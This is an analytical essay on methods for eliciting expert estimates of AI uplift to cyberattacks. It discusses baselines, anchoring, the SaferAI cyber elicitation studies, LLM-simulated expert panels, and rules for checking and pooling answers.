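Experts can estimate the chance of success at baseline and with the AI, or they can estimate the uplift directly as a difference or a ratio. Most advice from health research favours separate estimates. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends asking for quantities that an expert might observe directly. A security consultant may have seen how often attackers get into a network, but will not have observed an uplift. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* likewise recommends asking about patients on the existing treatment and patients on the new one separately, because doctors find this easier than estimating an odds ratio.

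The primer also recommends asking experts about the new treatment only if they have used it, and otherwise asking about the existing treatment alone. Nobody has watched attackers use an unreleased AI system, so a team that followed this advice strictly would ask only for a baseline. But a release decision can't wait for such observations, so experts have to extrapolate from tests of the system and from earlier AI. The team should expect their estimates of misuse with the system to be less reliable than their baseline estimates.

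A decent argument for asking about the change instead is that an expert may know from experience that a tool halves the time a task takes, without knowing how often attackers finish the task. If one expert puts the chance of success at 20% without the system and 30% with it, and another says 40% and 60%, they disagree about both levels but agree that the system multiplies the chance by 1.5. If the team has good data for the baseline, that ratio may be the most useful thing the experts can offer. Even so, asking for both levels gives an analyst more information, because the analyst can calculate the ratio from them but can't recover them from the ratio alone.

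Two levels don't by themselves show how uncertain an expert is about the uplift. The primer warns that people will anchor one level on the other, so an analyst shouldn't treat them as independent. They are also related for a better reason, since an expert who is unsure how well companies defend themselves will be unsure about both worlds in the same direction. If *σ*₀ and *σ*₁ are the standard deviations of the expert's uncertainty about the two levels, and *ρ* is the correlation between them, then

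variance of the uplift = *σ*₀² + *σ*₁² − 2*ρσ*₀*σ*₁.

Suppose an expert expects an uplift of 14 points, and their estimates of the baseline and of the level with the system each have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the two levels were independent, the standard deviation of the uplift would be about 14 points, and the expert would seem unsure whether the system helps at all. With a correlation of 0.8, it would be only about 6 points. Few experts can estimate a correlation, so it is easier to ask for the two levels and then for the lowest and highest plausible difference between them.

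### Which question comes first

Asking for the baseline first can anchor an expert's second estimate, though the order seems natural because the world with the system is described as a change from the baseline. For example, an expert who would have said 40% if asked only about the new system might start from a baseline of 26%, adjust upwards and stop at 36%. The reported uplift would then be 10 points instead of 14.

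Reversing the order doesn't help. The same expert would start from 40%, adjust downwards and perhaps stop at 30%, again giving an uplift of 10 points. Giving half the panel each order would make the average levels 28% and 38%, still 10 points apart. If anchoring works on uplift questions as it did in the census exercise, any design in which one person gives both answers in quick succession will tend to understate the uplift.

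Mixing the orders does allow a check, however. The team can compare only the first answer each expert gave, which nothing had yet anchored. In this example, the first answers would average 26% and 40%, and the 14-point gap would reveal the missing 4 points. The trouble is sample size. If experts' estimates of each level vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, and ten people answer each question first, the gap between the two averages has a standard error of

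√(15² ÷ 10 + 15² ÷ 10) ≈ 6.7 points.

A panel of 20 would therefore struggle to detect a 4-point bias.

Separate panels for the baseline and the uplift would avoid this kind of anchoring but would add the same noise. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that people who understand both a field and AI are rarer than specialists in the field alone. With separate panels, incident responders who know little about AI could help estimate a no-AI baseline, leaving the rarer experts to estimate the world with the system. But a baseline that includes existing AI would need both kinds of knowledge. A cheaper option is to question the same people a week or two apart without showing them their earlier answers, though some will remember them.

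An anchor can also be useful. *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment* describes a study in which experts estimated when no patients would still be alive. This estimate served as an anchor and helped them think about the shape of the whole survival curve. A baseline could similarly stop an expert from giving a figure for the new system that is implausible given what attackers already achieve. The team has to weigh that benefit against the risk of understating the uplift.

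### Asking about steps or the final outcome

A team can ask experts for the chance of each step in an attack and multiply the answers, or it can describe the AI system and ask how much damage the system would cause in a year. Murray and colleagues mostly break attacks into steps, though they set out the arguments for both approaches. Narrow questions are easier to think about, and the team can see from the answers which steps contribute most to the risk and where defences would help. But a list of steps will leave out routes that an experienced person would have taken into account without thinking. Experts may also imagine different methods at each step, so the product of their answers may not match any attack that could really happen.

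The strongest argument for asking directly about damage is that attackers and defenders react. In the running example, the new system raises expected damage from $26 million to $40 million a year, or to $60 million if attackers also make 150 attempts instead of 100. If companies then improve their defences and cut the success rate to 30%, the damage is $45 million. Someone estimating annual damage may consider these reactions, but a panel that estimates only the chance of each step never does.

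Critics of the step-by-step approach also distrust the agreement it produces. If experts agree about every step but not about total damage, they presumably disagree about how the steps fit together. The team's formula hides that disagreement, because the team alone chose it. Defenders reply that experts who disagree about total damage may be picturing different scenarios. Narrow questions keep everyone considering the same scenario, so any remaining differences are more likely to be real disagreements. Both arguments seem right, but neither shows which method gives more accurate totals.

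Small errors matter more when a team multiplies the probabilities of several steps. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a 64% chance of success without the new system and 74% with it. The attack succeeds 26% of the time without the system and 41% with it, a rise of about 14 points. If anchoring leads experts to say 71% for each step instead of 74%, the attack's estimated chance of success with the system falls to 36% and the uplift to about 10 points, a third less. More steps also mean more relationships between parameters to account for. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters form ten pairs, while ten form 45, and that an AI system that is good at one step is likely to be good at others.

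Research on splitting questions gives only partial guidance. The textbook *Uncertain Judgements* cites three studies, from 1988 to 1996, as evidence that breaking a quantity into parts improves estimates. None concerned AI misuse. Other experiments show that how a question is divided can change the answer. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* recounts a 1978 study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein in which people gave probabilities for the reasons a car might fail to start. One group had seven categories, and another had three of those seven plus "all other problems". The second group gave the three shared categories higher probabilities than the first group did.

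A small exercise on Olympic medals found a similar effect. Participants gave China an average 7.7% chance of winning fewer than 60 medals when that was one category. When the researcher split it into "50 to 59" and "less than 50", the two parts added up to 10.4%. People seem to spread probability too evenly over the categories they see. An expert who divides successful attacks between "no AI" and "AI" might therefore give AI a smaller share than one who sees "no AI", "chatbots", "agents" and "specialised tools". That would distort an estimate of the present mixture. The effect is less relevant to estimates for the steps of an attack, because each step has its own probability and these don't have to add up to 100%.

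Asking both kinds of question is better if the panel has time. The team can build one estimate from the steps, ask separately for annual damage, and have the experts explain any large gap between the two. Both questions must use the same baseline statement. The statement about the 50 programmers keeps attempts and defences fixed, so the question about annual damage must keep them fixed too.

### A question sequence for the running example

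The following sequence combines ideas from this research, but it is not a published standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The four-part questions and the private rounds come from IDEA. The early restatement is an addition, meant to catch experts who are imagining different scenarios but happen to give similar numbers. Before the sequence starts, each expert reads the full statement about the 50 programmers and answers a practice question, such as what the temperature will be at noon tomorrow.

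1. **Restate the baseline.** "In your own words, who are the attackers, what AI do they have, and what counts as a success? What stays the same if the new system arrives?" The coordinator corrects clear misreadings before the expert gives any number. If several people misread the same sentence, the team rewrites it for everyone.
2. **Estimate the baseline.** "Without the new system, how many of the 100 attempts would succeed?" The expert gives the lowest and highest plausible numbers, a best guess and a confidence level. The team doesn't reveal its own figure.
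3. **Estimate the world with the system.** The team repeats the statement, marking the sentences that have changed, and asks for the same four parts.
4. **Check the implied uplift.** An expert who answered 26 and 40 sees: "Your answers imply 14 more successes a year, or about 1.5 times as many. Is that what you believe?" The expert may change either level, then gives the lowest and highest plausible number of extra successes.
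5. **Discuss.** The panel sees everyone's restatements and estimates under code names. The facilitator compares the restatements first, then the baselines and then the uplifts, and only now introduces the team's records. Experts with matching uplifts but different baselines explain their reasoning too.
6. **Revise.** Each expert privately answers the baseline, system and uplift questions again, and notes whether any change came from new evidence or from a new understanding of the question.

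The check in step 4 partly offsets anchoring, because it gives experts who have adjusted too little a chance to notice that the gap looks small. It could also push experts towards a number that merely sounds respectable, so the team should keep the answers from both before and after the check.

Hemming and colleagues recommend asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face elicitation. For one new system, this sequence has three numerical questions per risk factor, so the first round for five or six factors would fill a day. For five levels of AI capability, it has 11 per factor, so a day wouldn't be enough for two factors. A team with that many questions could use the full sequence for the few factors that most affect the total and give the experts a baseline for the rest, recording which figures the experts estimated and which they were given.

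## What cyber elicitation studies found

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI have run two studies in which they gave cybersecurity experts a baseline and asked how AI would change it. The published answers and comments show that experts can easily accept a baseline number and still disagree about the circumstances it describes.

### The March 2025 pilot

In the pilot, Murray and colleagues described a crime group that sends targeted phishing emails to a company in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, gets into its systems and installs malware. The experts had to estimate only one step, developing and deploying the malware. They were to assume that the earlier steps had succeeded and that the group had full access to an LLM's capabilities. The researchers told them that the group would succeed 25% of the time without an LLM.

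The experts then looked at five Cybench tasks, from the easiest to the hardest. For each, they estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest the LLM could solve. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took on each task, so the five tasks formed a rough scale of AI capability.

The workshop lasted two hours, with 15 minutes per task for reading and answering, discussing, and revising. Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted, nine took part and seven stayed to the end. Two experts were excluded for misreading the question, which left only five on the three hardest tasks. The paper doesn't say what the two misunderstood, so their exclusion isn't evidence that the baseline in particular confused them.

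The experts worked in two groups, whose average final answers were very different.

| Fastest human time on the hardest task the LLM can solve | Group A | Group B | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the LLMs of early 2025 raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that LLMs able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. However, the average of 58% for the hardest task doesn't reflect any expert's view, since three experts answered 70% or more and two answered 38%.

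Group A reasoned that many crime groups have limited technical skills, so an LLM that could solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that competition puzzles were too tidy to be good evidence about real malware development, and that few criminals knew how to use an LLM well. The groups disagreed partly about AI and partly about what attackers are like.

The discussions may also have widened the split. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard a task was to how closely it resembled a real network. If members of each group influenced one another, the five answers are closer to two independent opinions than to five.

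The order of the tasks may also have affected the estimates. Some participants said they felt inclined to raise their estimate each time because every new task was harder than the last.

### What the experts read into 25%

The 25% came from professional forecasters in an earlier study, which the pilot paper lists as forthcoming: *Estimating the marginal risk of LLMs* (Murray, Dreksler, Schuett and others). The pilot paper defines the figure only as the chance that the attacker develops malware without an LLM's help. It doesn't include the question the forecasters answered or the range of their answers.

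The cybersecurity experts soon asked for missing details, including what level of defence to assume, how skilled the average crime group was at using LLMs, and how long the group had to succeed. The questions about defence and time apply to the baseline as much as to the world with AI. The forecasters must have assumed something about both to arrive at 25%, but we can't tell from the number what they assumed.

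One expert in Group A tried to infer the attacker's skills from the baseline chance of success. For the easiest task, this expert expected little uplift because the task tested skills that an actor with a 25% chance of success "likely already has". The approach was sensible, but a skilled group facing strong defences and a clumsy group facing weak ones could both have a 25% chance. An LLM that let anyone write malware as well as the skilled group would add nothing for that group, but might raise the clumsy group's chance from 25% to 60%.

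The same expert wondered whether an LLM would help more than the attackers' existing tools and "products they can buy". If the 25% already allows for commercial attack tools, an LLM that merely replaces them adds little, but it would add more if the forecasters had imagined attackers working from scratch.

This expert's comments also mentioned moving and spreading through the company's network, which the scenario assigned to the next step. An expert who includes some of that movement in the malware step is estimating a longer task than the one the 25% applies to. The team called the step "development and deployment" but asked about "creating malware", which left some room for confusion.

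Every member of Group B gave at least one answer such as 25.1% or 25.5%. Nobody can judge a crime group's chances to a tenth of a percentage point, so these experts presumably took the 25% as given and added a small amount for the LLM. Their answers are best read as estimates of the uplift, and they don't show whether the experts would have chosen 25% themselves.

Another Group B expert first answered 75% on the easiest task, then lowered the estimate to 30% after five minutes of discussion. The expert left no written reason, but such a large change looks more like a corrected misreading than a response to new evidence. If so, an online survey without discussion would have recorded the mistaken 75%.

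### The December 2025 panel

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for their larger study, and nine took part. The panel worked on one of the nine cyber models, which covered a ransomware attack on a company with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers were a syndicate of about ten people with roughly $1 million in resources. The researchers supplied baseline figures, mostly from historical records, and followed the IDEA protocol. Superforecasters led the discussion.

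Each expert had to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds, covering ten risk factors at five levels of AI capability, with a written reason for each. To reduce the burden, the team skipped steps with a baseline chance of at least 85%, which AI could multiply by at most 1.18. Skipping one such step is reasonable, but the omitted effects compound. If three skipped steps each had a baseline chance of 85% and AI made all of them certain, the overall chance would rise by a factor of 1.63, and the study would leave out the entire increase.

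One of the two experts who gave odd answers put the figure for the world with AI at a third of the supplied baseline. Murray and colleagues suggest that this expert ignored the baseline. Alternatively, the expert may have thought the baseline was far too high and reported what they believed, in which case they might still have expected AI to help attackers. Because the team never asked experts for their own baselines, it is impossible to tell from the numbers which explanation is right.

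The other expert gave the same answer for a risk factor at all five capability levels, which may have been carelessness or a considered view. During the discussion, some panelists argued that the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation isn't technical, since one well-known gang had demanded a deposit from new partners. An expert who accepted this argument could reasonably expect the number of attackers to stay the same however capable AI became.

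The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as they might if they recognised that others disagreed. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. An expert who is far from the group and very confident may know something the others don't, or may be answering a different question.

### Why experts disagreed more about quantities

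The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than for probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be because a probability can't exceed 100%. From a baseline of 25%, an expert can at most quadruple the probability, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

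*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which reran the exercise with simulated experts, reports some of the figures. The baseline was ten actors making 200 attempts each. For AI that could solve only the easiest of the tasks shown, the human panel's average first-round estimates were 22 actors and 354 attempts each. Multiplying those averages gives nearly four times as many attacks as the baseline. The experts may have thought that quite weak AI would have a dramatic effect, or some of them may have had a larger population of attackers in mind from the start. A few very high answers could also have pulled up the averages.

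The workshop notes suggest that experts may have been confused about whom to count as additional attackers. Some argued that even without any new criminals, more of the "initial 200" groups of similar ability might take up this kind of attack. An expert who counts only newcomers will therefore expect a much smaller increase than one who also counts existing groups that change their methods.

Experts also had to decide what an "average" attacker was. In the discussion, some said that AI would raise the average chance of success by helping weaker groups. Others replied that weaker groups may carry out fewer attacks, so helping them would matter less. The size of the effect depends on whether the baseline is an average over groups or over attacks. Suppose two strong groups carry out 80 attacks between them and succeed 40% of the time, while eight weak groups carry out 20 attacks and succeed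 10% of the time. If AI raises the weak groups' success rate to 30% and leaves the strong groups' rate unchanged, the average over groups rises from 16% to 32%, but the average over attacks rises only from 34% to 38%.

| Average taken over | Baseline | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 16% | 32% | 16 points |
| Attempts | 34% | 38% | 4 points |

Two experts could agree about every group and still report uplifts that differ by a factor of four. If a risk model multiplies the chance of success by the total number of attempts, that chance should be the average over all attempts.

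### Simulated experts

The human panel covered only one of the nine models. For the others, Murray and colleagues used an LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware model to compare them with the human panel.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Because the risk model multiplies its factors, these gaps compounded, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

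The simulated experts also sometimes estimated less uplift for AI that could solve a harder task, although the instructions said that it could solve all the easier ones too. They may have been responding to how relevant each task was to the attack, or the team may have ranked the tasks badly. The human panel saw all the task descriptions together, which may have encouraged its members to give estimates that rose steadily with task difficulty.

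In two of the models without a human panel, the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI of late 2025 made attacks *less* harmful than the baseline. The LLM's explanation was that unreliable tools can slow attackers down or mislead them. Murray and colleagues also identify a statistical cause, which is that the baseline estimates often had wide, lopsided ranges while the simulated experts gave narrower, more symmetrical ones.

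This can lower the expected harm even when the best guess goes up. For quantities, the team fits a distribution with lowest value *a*, most likely value *m* and highest value *b*, whose mean is

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6.

Suppose the baseline for attempts per year has a most likely value of 10 and a range of 5 to 60, which gives a mean of 17.5. A simulated expert then estimates that AI will raise the most likely value to 12, with a range of 8 to 16, which gives a mean of only 12. The expert has predicted more attempts, but the modelled mean falls by 31%. Human experts could cause the same problem if someone else had set the baseline range, so having the same people estimate both the baseline and the AI scenario in the same format is safer.

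### A baseline that simulated experts misread

Lorenz and Fritz repeated both SaferAI studies with five simulated experts on each of two LLMs, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. In the rerun of the March pilot, GPT-5.1's averages differed from Group A's by a mean of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Whether GPT-5.1 agreed with the experts therefore depends on which group one uses as the standard.

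The rerun of the December study revealed a problem with one baseline. The experts' worksheet listed 30% as the share of victims who pay a ransom and $550,000 as the average payment among those who pay. The experts then had to estimate the average ransom across all successful attacks. In each simulated panel, four of the five experts multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000, whereas the human panel started from $550,000. When Lorenz and Fritz specified that the question covered only victims who pay, every simulated expert started close to $550,000.

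Lorenz and Fritz treat $550,000 as the intended baseline. But taken literally, the original question covered all successful attacks, including those in which nobody pays, so the simulated experts' reading was defensible. If the risk model multiplies the ransom by the payment rate in a separate step, $550,000 is the right baseline. Otherwise, starting from $550,000 overstates the baseline ransom by a factor of 3.3.

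The next table gives each panel's median first-round answer for the most capable AI. The last column shows that median divided by the baseline most of the panel started from.

| Panel | Starting baseline | Ransom with the most capable AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | $550,000 | $750,000 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.1, original wording | $165,000 | $220,000 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.1, clearer wording | $550,000 | $700,000 | 1.3 |
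| Opus 4.1, original wording | $165,000 | $575,000 | 3.5 |
| Opus 4.1, clearer wording | $550,000 | $1,000,000 | 1.8 |

Under the original wording, GPT-5.1's panel and the human panel both expected AI to raise ransoms by about a third, although their final estimates were far apart, at $220,000 and $750,000. Opus 4.1's final estimate of $575,000 was much closer to the humans', but its simulated experts started from a low baseline and expected ransoms to more than triple. An analyst who compared only the final dollar amounts would have wrongly concluded that Opus 4.1 was closer to the humans on how much AI adds.

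Discussion made the misreading worse for Opus 4.1. One of its simulated experts had started from $550,000 and answered $575,000 for the weakest AI. After seeing the panel's average of $254,000, it cut its answer to $275,000 because the original was an outlier. A simulated expert run on GPT-5.1 in the same position kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others were mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

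The written reasons didn't always reveal the problem either. Opus 4.1's simulated experts wrote about modest increases and better identification of valuable data, but never mentioned the $165,000, which appeared only in the model's reasoning traces (the text it produces before answering). Human experts don't produce these traces, so a team has to ask them directly what baseline they used.

### Does agreement show that the baseline was understood?

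Agreement between simulated and human experts is weak evidence that either understood the baseline, because in the Opus 4.1 case two panels gave fairly similar answers from different starting points. Panels that share a baseline can also disagree widely about AI's effect. All three panels started from a baseline of ten attackers, but for the most capable AI, the final median estimate was 30 for the human panel, 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Opus 4.1.

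Supplying the baseline also produces some of the agreement between estimates. Lorenz and Fritz found that simulated and human panels gave the closest estimates when the imagined AI was weak, and that the gap grew as the AI became more capable. With weak AI, everyone who adds a little to the supplied 25% will give a similar answer. Only 15% of the human experts' written reasons in the December study mentioned the supplied baseline, so most answers include no direct record of how the expert used it.

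Lorenz and Fritz also tested whether LLMs could predict an AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark from other agents' scores. The two main models' predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.91 to 0.98, which is useful evidence that they can reason about AI capabilities. But the models didn't have to estimate what would happen without AI, so the test can't show whether they understand a counterfactual baseline.

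Simulated experts that run on the same LLM give similar estimates, so five of them aren't equivalent to five people. In the rerun of the December study, estimates from different personas on the same LLM differed by only 2.4 percentage points per task in the first round, and by 0.5 after the personas saw the panel's feedback. Estimates from the same persona on different LLMs still differed by 4.4 points after feedback. A team that wants variety would therefore gain more from using several LLMs than from adding personas.

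Simulated experts may be more useful for testing questions than for answering them. Rerunning the December study on GPT-5.1 cost about $11, so a team could test a draft worksheet many times before using a month of a real expert's time. The ransom case suggests that these tests would expose some ambiguous baselines. They wouldn't replace a trial with people, who read that worksheet differently from simulated experts.

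### What a handful of experts can support

Samples this small can't give a precise average. For the hardest task in the March pilot, a standard 95% confidence interval around the five experts' average of 58% runs from about 35% to 81%, even if they answered independently. The experts in these studies also weren't a random sample. Only nine of the 43 approached for the December study took part, and people who volunteer for weeks of work on AI risk may take that risk more seriously than their colleagues do.

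A small panel is much better at finding unclear questions than at measuring how often experts misread them. If one expert in five would misread a baseline in a particular way, a panel of five has a 67% chance of including at least one such person, and a panel of nine has an 87% chance, though the team still has to notice the misreading. Two of the nine people in the March pilot misread the question, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 60%.

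Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers in the December study, which they regard as a starting point for criticism. Comparisons within a panel are probably more reliable than the absolute estimates. Both human panels expected more capable AI to help attackers more, but the way the team presented the tasks may have encouraged that pattern in both studies.

The estimates for "current" AI are also out of date. The March pilot used the term for models such as GPT-4o and o1, and the December study used it for the best systems of October 2025, which solved about 55% of Cybench. Sperisen and colleagues found that by April 2026 a coding agent could solve every challenge in RAND's earlier trial, so the estimates for AI that solves the whole benchmark may now be more relevant.

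Because the experts tied their answers to benchmark tasks, a reader can look up a newer model's score and find the matching estimate. But the experts answered in 2025 and presumably pictured that year's attackers and defences. If companies have since improved their defences, both the 25% baseline and the estimates built on it may be too high.

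## Checking that the answers match, and pooling them

After the last round, the team has a set of estimates from each expert and usually wants to combine them into a single figure or distribution for its risk model. A pooling formula will produce a result even if the experts answered different questions, so the team has to check first that they all answered the same one.

### What has to match

Two answers belong in the same average only if they match in seven respects.

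| What has to match | Example of two answers that don't match |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The chance that an attack succeeds; the damage it does |
| Actor | Programmers with no security training; professional criminals |
| Comparator | No AI; AI already released |
| Date | Tools and defences of January 2027; those of December 2027 |
| Conditions | The chance of a step once earlier steps have succeeded; the chance of getting through all of them |
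| Adoption | Every actor uses the new system; a quarter of actors do |
| Unit | Percentage points; a ratio |

Mismatched units are the easiest to fix, because an analyst who has both of an expert's levels can convert percentage points into a ratio without asking the expert again. Fixing the other mismatches requires information that the expert's answer doesn't contain.

The experts don't have to agree on the numbers. One may think that the 50 programmers in the running example succeed in 26 of 100 attempts today, and another that they succeed in 10, and pooling is meant to combine such estimates. To tell a difference of opinion from a mismatch, the team can check whether the baseline statement specifies what the experts disagree about. The statement specifies that the target companies install security updates within 30 days, so an expert who pictures a company that never updates has answered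 a different question. Experts can disagree about how well companies that update on this schedule resist attack, because the statement doesn't specify that, and their estimates can still be averaged.

When a team compares averages between rounds, it should also include only the experts who answered in both. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, only 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds, so an average could change between rounds because experts left as well as because they changed their minds.

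### Three experts who agree about everything

Suppose a team asks three experts how many percentage points a new system would add to attackers' chance of success over "normal use". All three hold exactly the beliefs in the running example, but each interprets "normal use" differently.

| Expert | Meaning given to "normal use" | Baseline | With the new system | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
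| A | No AI | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| B | Present mixture | 26% | 40% | 14 points |
| C | Existing AI | 32% | 40% | 8 points |

The mean is 14 points and the standard deviation is 6. A standard 95% confidence interval around the mean runs from about −1 to 29 points, so a reader would conclude that the panel can't rule out that the system gives attackers no help. But the experts don't disagree about anything. The spread comes from the wording of the question and doesn't measure how uncertain they are.

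The mean equals the uplift over the present mixture only because the panel split evenly. If Expert C had also compared the system with no AI, the mean would have been 18, even though no expert's view of the system would have changed.

Averaging over different readings of a question is sometimes correct. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out which pooling rule gives the right probability in each situation. In one of their cases, a question about "Cambridge" could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of one city and an 80% chance of being true of the other, and each city is equally likely to be the one meant, the claim has a 55% chance of being true, which is the ordinary average.

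That reasoning applies when the baseline depends on something nobody knows yet. In an earlier example, a new open model added 8 points if the safeguards on existing AI failed and 16 if they held. If each outcome is equally likely, averaging them is right and gives an expected uplift of 12 points. The same reasoning doesn't justify the 14 points, because there the decision-maker can say which comparison the decision needs.

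Experts who give identical answers may also be using different baselines. Suppose one expert thinks AI raises the chance of success from 20% to 30%, and another thinks it goes from 40% to 50%. Both report a rise of 10 percentage points. If they have the same attackers and tools in mind, they disagree about how often attacks succeed, and the team can pool their levels to get a rise from 30% to 40%. If one expert's baseline is attackers without AI and the other's is attackers with existing AI, the team shouldn't pool their answers.

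The hidden difference in baselines matters when someone applies the result to another baseline. A rise from 20% to 30% is a ratio of 1.5, while a rise from 40% to 50% is a ratio of 1.25. Applied to a measured baseline of 26%, those ratios give 39% and 32.5%. Both experts answered 10 points, but their ratios now imply increases of 13 and 6.5 points.

### Checks before pooling

The most useful check is to read each expert's restatement of the baseline next to their numbers. This would immediately distinguish Experts A, B and C. It also catches an expert who has consistently used the wrong baseline, even if their numbers look sensible.

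The analyst should then add each expert's uplift to that expert's own baseline to get the level the answer implies. All three levels are 40%, so the experts agree. Adding the same uplifts to a common baseline of 26% gives 46%, 40% and 34%, which makes the experts seem to disagree about how dangerous the system is.

Implied probabilities also have to stay between 0% and 100%. If an expert says that AI multiplies the chance of success by 3.5, the baseline can't be 32%, since that would give 112%, but it could be 20%, which would give 70%. An impossible result is often a sign that the expert had another baseline in mind. The analyst should test the top of the expert's range as well as the best guess.

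Uplift shouldn't fall as AI becomes more capable if the stronger AI can do everything the weaker one can and nothing else changes. If an expert's estimates do fall, the reasons suggested for the simulated experts may apply, or the expert may have assumed that defences improve alongside the AI, which the baseline statement rules out. The team should ask the expert why the estimates fall before smoothing them.

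An expert who estimates that AI *lowers* the chance or scale of harm should give a reason, such as a higher risk of detection. Otherwise the team can't tell whether the answer is a considered view or a rejection of the supplied baseline, as happened with one of the SaferAI panel's answers. Even small decreases deserve attention, because Murray and colleagues found that slight decreases in several factors of the espionage model produced a large decrease in total risk. If an expert lowers each of four factors by 10%, their product falls by 34%.

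Murray and colleagues also tested their simulated experts in two ways that would work with human experts. They varied the attacker's capability and the target's defences, and found that the estimates moved in sensible directions. They then estimated the uplift from the same AI systems using results from two different benchmarks, and report that the paired estimates were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. A human panel could answer a few such paired questions without knowing that both describe the same system. A large gap between the answers would show that they depended more on the description than on the AI.

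### Repairing a mismatch

The best way to fix an answer that used the wrong baseline is to ask the expert again, because only the expert knows what they would have answered with the right one. A neutral question works better than a correction: "You answered 8 points. What AI do attackers have without the new system, and how often do they succeed?" Asking again takes time, especially if the panel has dispersed. By then the expert may also have seen the group's average and may adjust their answer towards it.

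If the expert can't answer again, an analyst can *re-base* the estimate, which means converting an uplift over one baseline into an uplift over another. This takes a bridging estimate of the gap between the two baselines. Expert C reports 8 points over existing AI. If existing AI adds 12 points over no AI, the new system's total uplift is

8 + 12 = 20 points.

Ratios multiply instead. The new system raises the chance from 32% to 40%, a ratio of 1.25, and existing AI raised it from 20% to 32%, a ratio of 1.6, so the total is

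1.25 × 1.6 = 2.0.

An analyst who adds the two relative increases, 25% and 60%, gets 85%, although the true increase is 100%.

The bridging estimate adds uncertainty to the total. If the 8 points have a standard deviation of 3 and the 12 points have one of 4, and their errors are independent, the total of 20 has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. But the errors are often related, because the bridge is measured up to the chance with existing AI and the new uplift is measured from it. If Expert C supplies both estimates and puts that chance 2 points too high, the bridge is 2 points too large and the new uplift 2 points too small, so the two errors cancel in the total.

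Errors don't cancel in this way when the bridge comes from someone else. Suppose another expert thinks existing AI raised the chance of success from 20% to 36%. Adding that 16-point bridge to Expert C's 8 points gives 24 points, which implies that attackers with the new system succeed 44% of the time, but Expert C said 40%. The analyst should use the expert's own bridge where there is one, and otherwise check the level that the total implies. The bridge must also describe the same actors, date and conditions as the estimate it extends. A bridge from no AI to the present mixture also needs an estimate of how many attackers use AI.

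If there is no credible way to convert answers from one baseline to another, the team can report separate results for each baseline. This avoids mixing answers to different questions, but each average is less precise because it comes from fewer experts. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of nine experts has a standard error of 5 points, and the average of three has a standard error of almost 9. Readers must also choose between the separate results, and those in a hurry may just average them.

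Excluding an answer is the last resort, for cases where nobody can work out what the expert meant. It discards an expert's work and gives the team an easy way to remove inconvenient views. The expert whose answer differs from the rest may even be the only one who read the question as the team intended. A team can limit these risks by writing its exclusion rule before it sees any numbers and publishing the pooled result with and without the excluded answers.

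### Which average to take

Once the answers match, the team has to choose a pooling rule. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes linear and logarithmic pooling as by far the most studied rules.

*Linear pooling* is the ordinary average of the probabilities. *Geometric pooling* uses the geometric mean, which for two estimates is the square root of their product. Suppose one expert gives an attack a 0.1% chance of success and another gives it 50%. The linear pool is about 25%, and the geometric mean is 2.2%. The geometric mean of the two chances of failure is 70.7%, so the pooled chances of success and failure don't add up to 100%. Scaling both up by the same factor until they do gives the attack a 3.1% chance, close to the 3% that *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives for the same two estimates.

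*Log-odds pooling* also gives 3.1%, using a different calculation. The analyst converts each probability to odds, averages the logarithms of the odds, and converts the average back to a probability. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this is the same method as geometric pooling with rescaling, which many authors call logarithmic pooling.

The gap between 25% and 3% can change a decision. Suppose a safeguard is certain to prevent a loss and costs a tenth as much as that loss. Under the cost-loss rule that Tammet and colleagues use, the safeguard is worth buying when the chance of the loss exceeds 10%. It is therefore worth buying at the linear pool's 25%, but not at the log-odds pool's 3%.

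Linear pooling suits estimates of expected harm. If either of two experts could be right and the team has no reason to favour one, the expected number of successes per hundred attempts is the average of their estimates. With *n* equally weighted experts, the linear pool is never less than the highest estimate divided by *n*, so experts who are sure that nothing will happen can't cancel out a serious warning. But one alarmist can keep the figure high. Log-odds pooling limits the alarmist's influence but gives a lot of influence to anyone who answers very close to zero.

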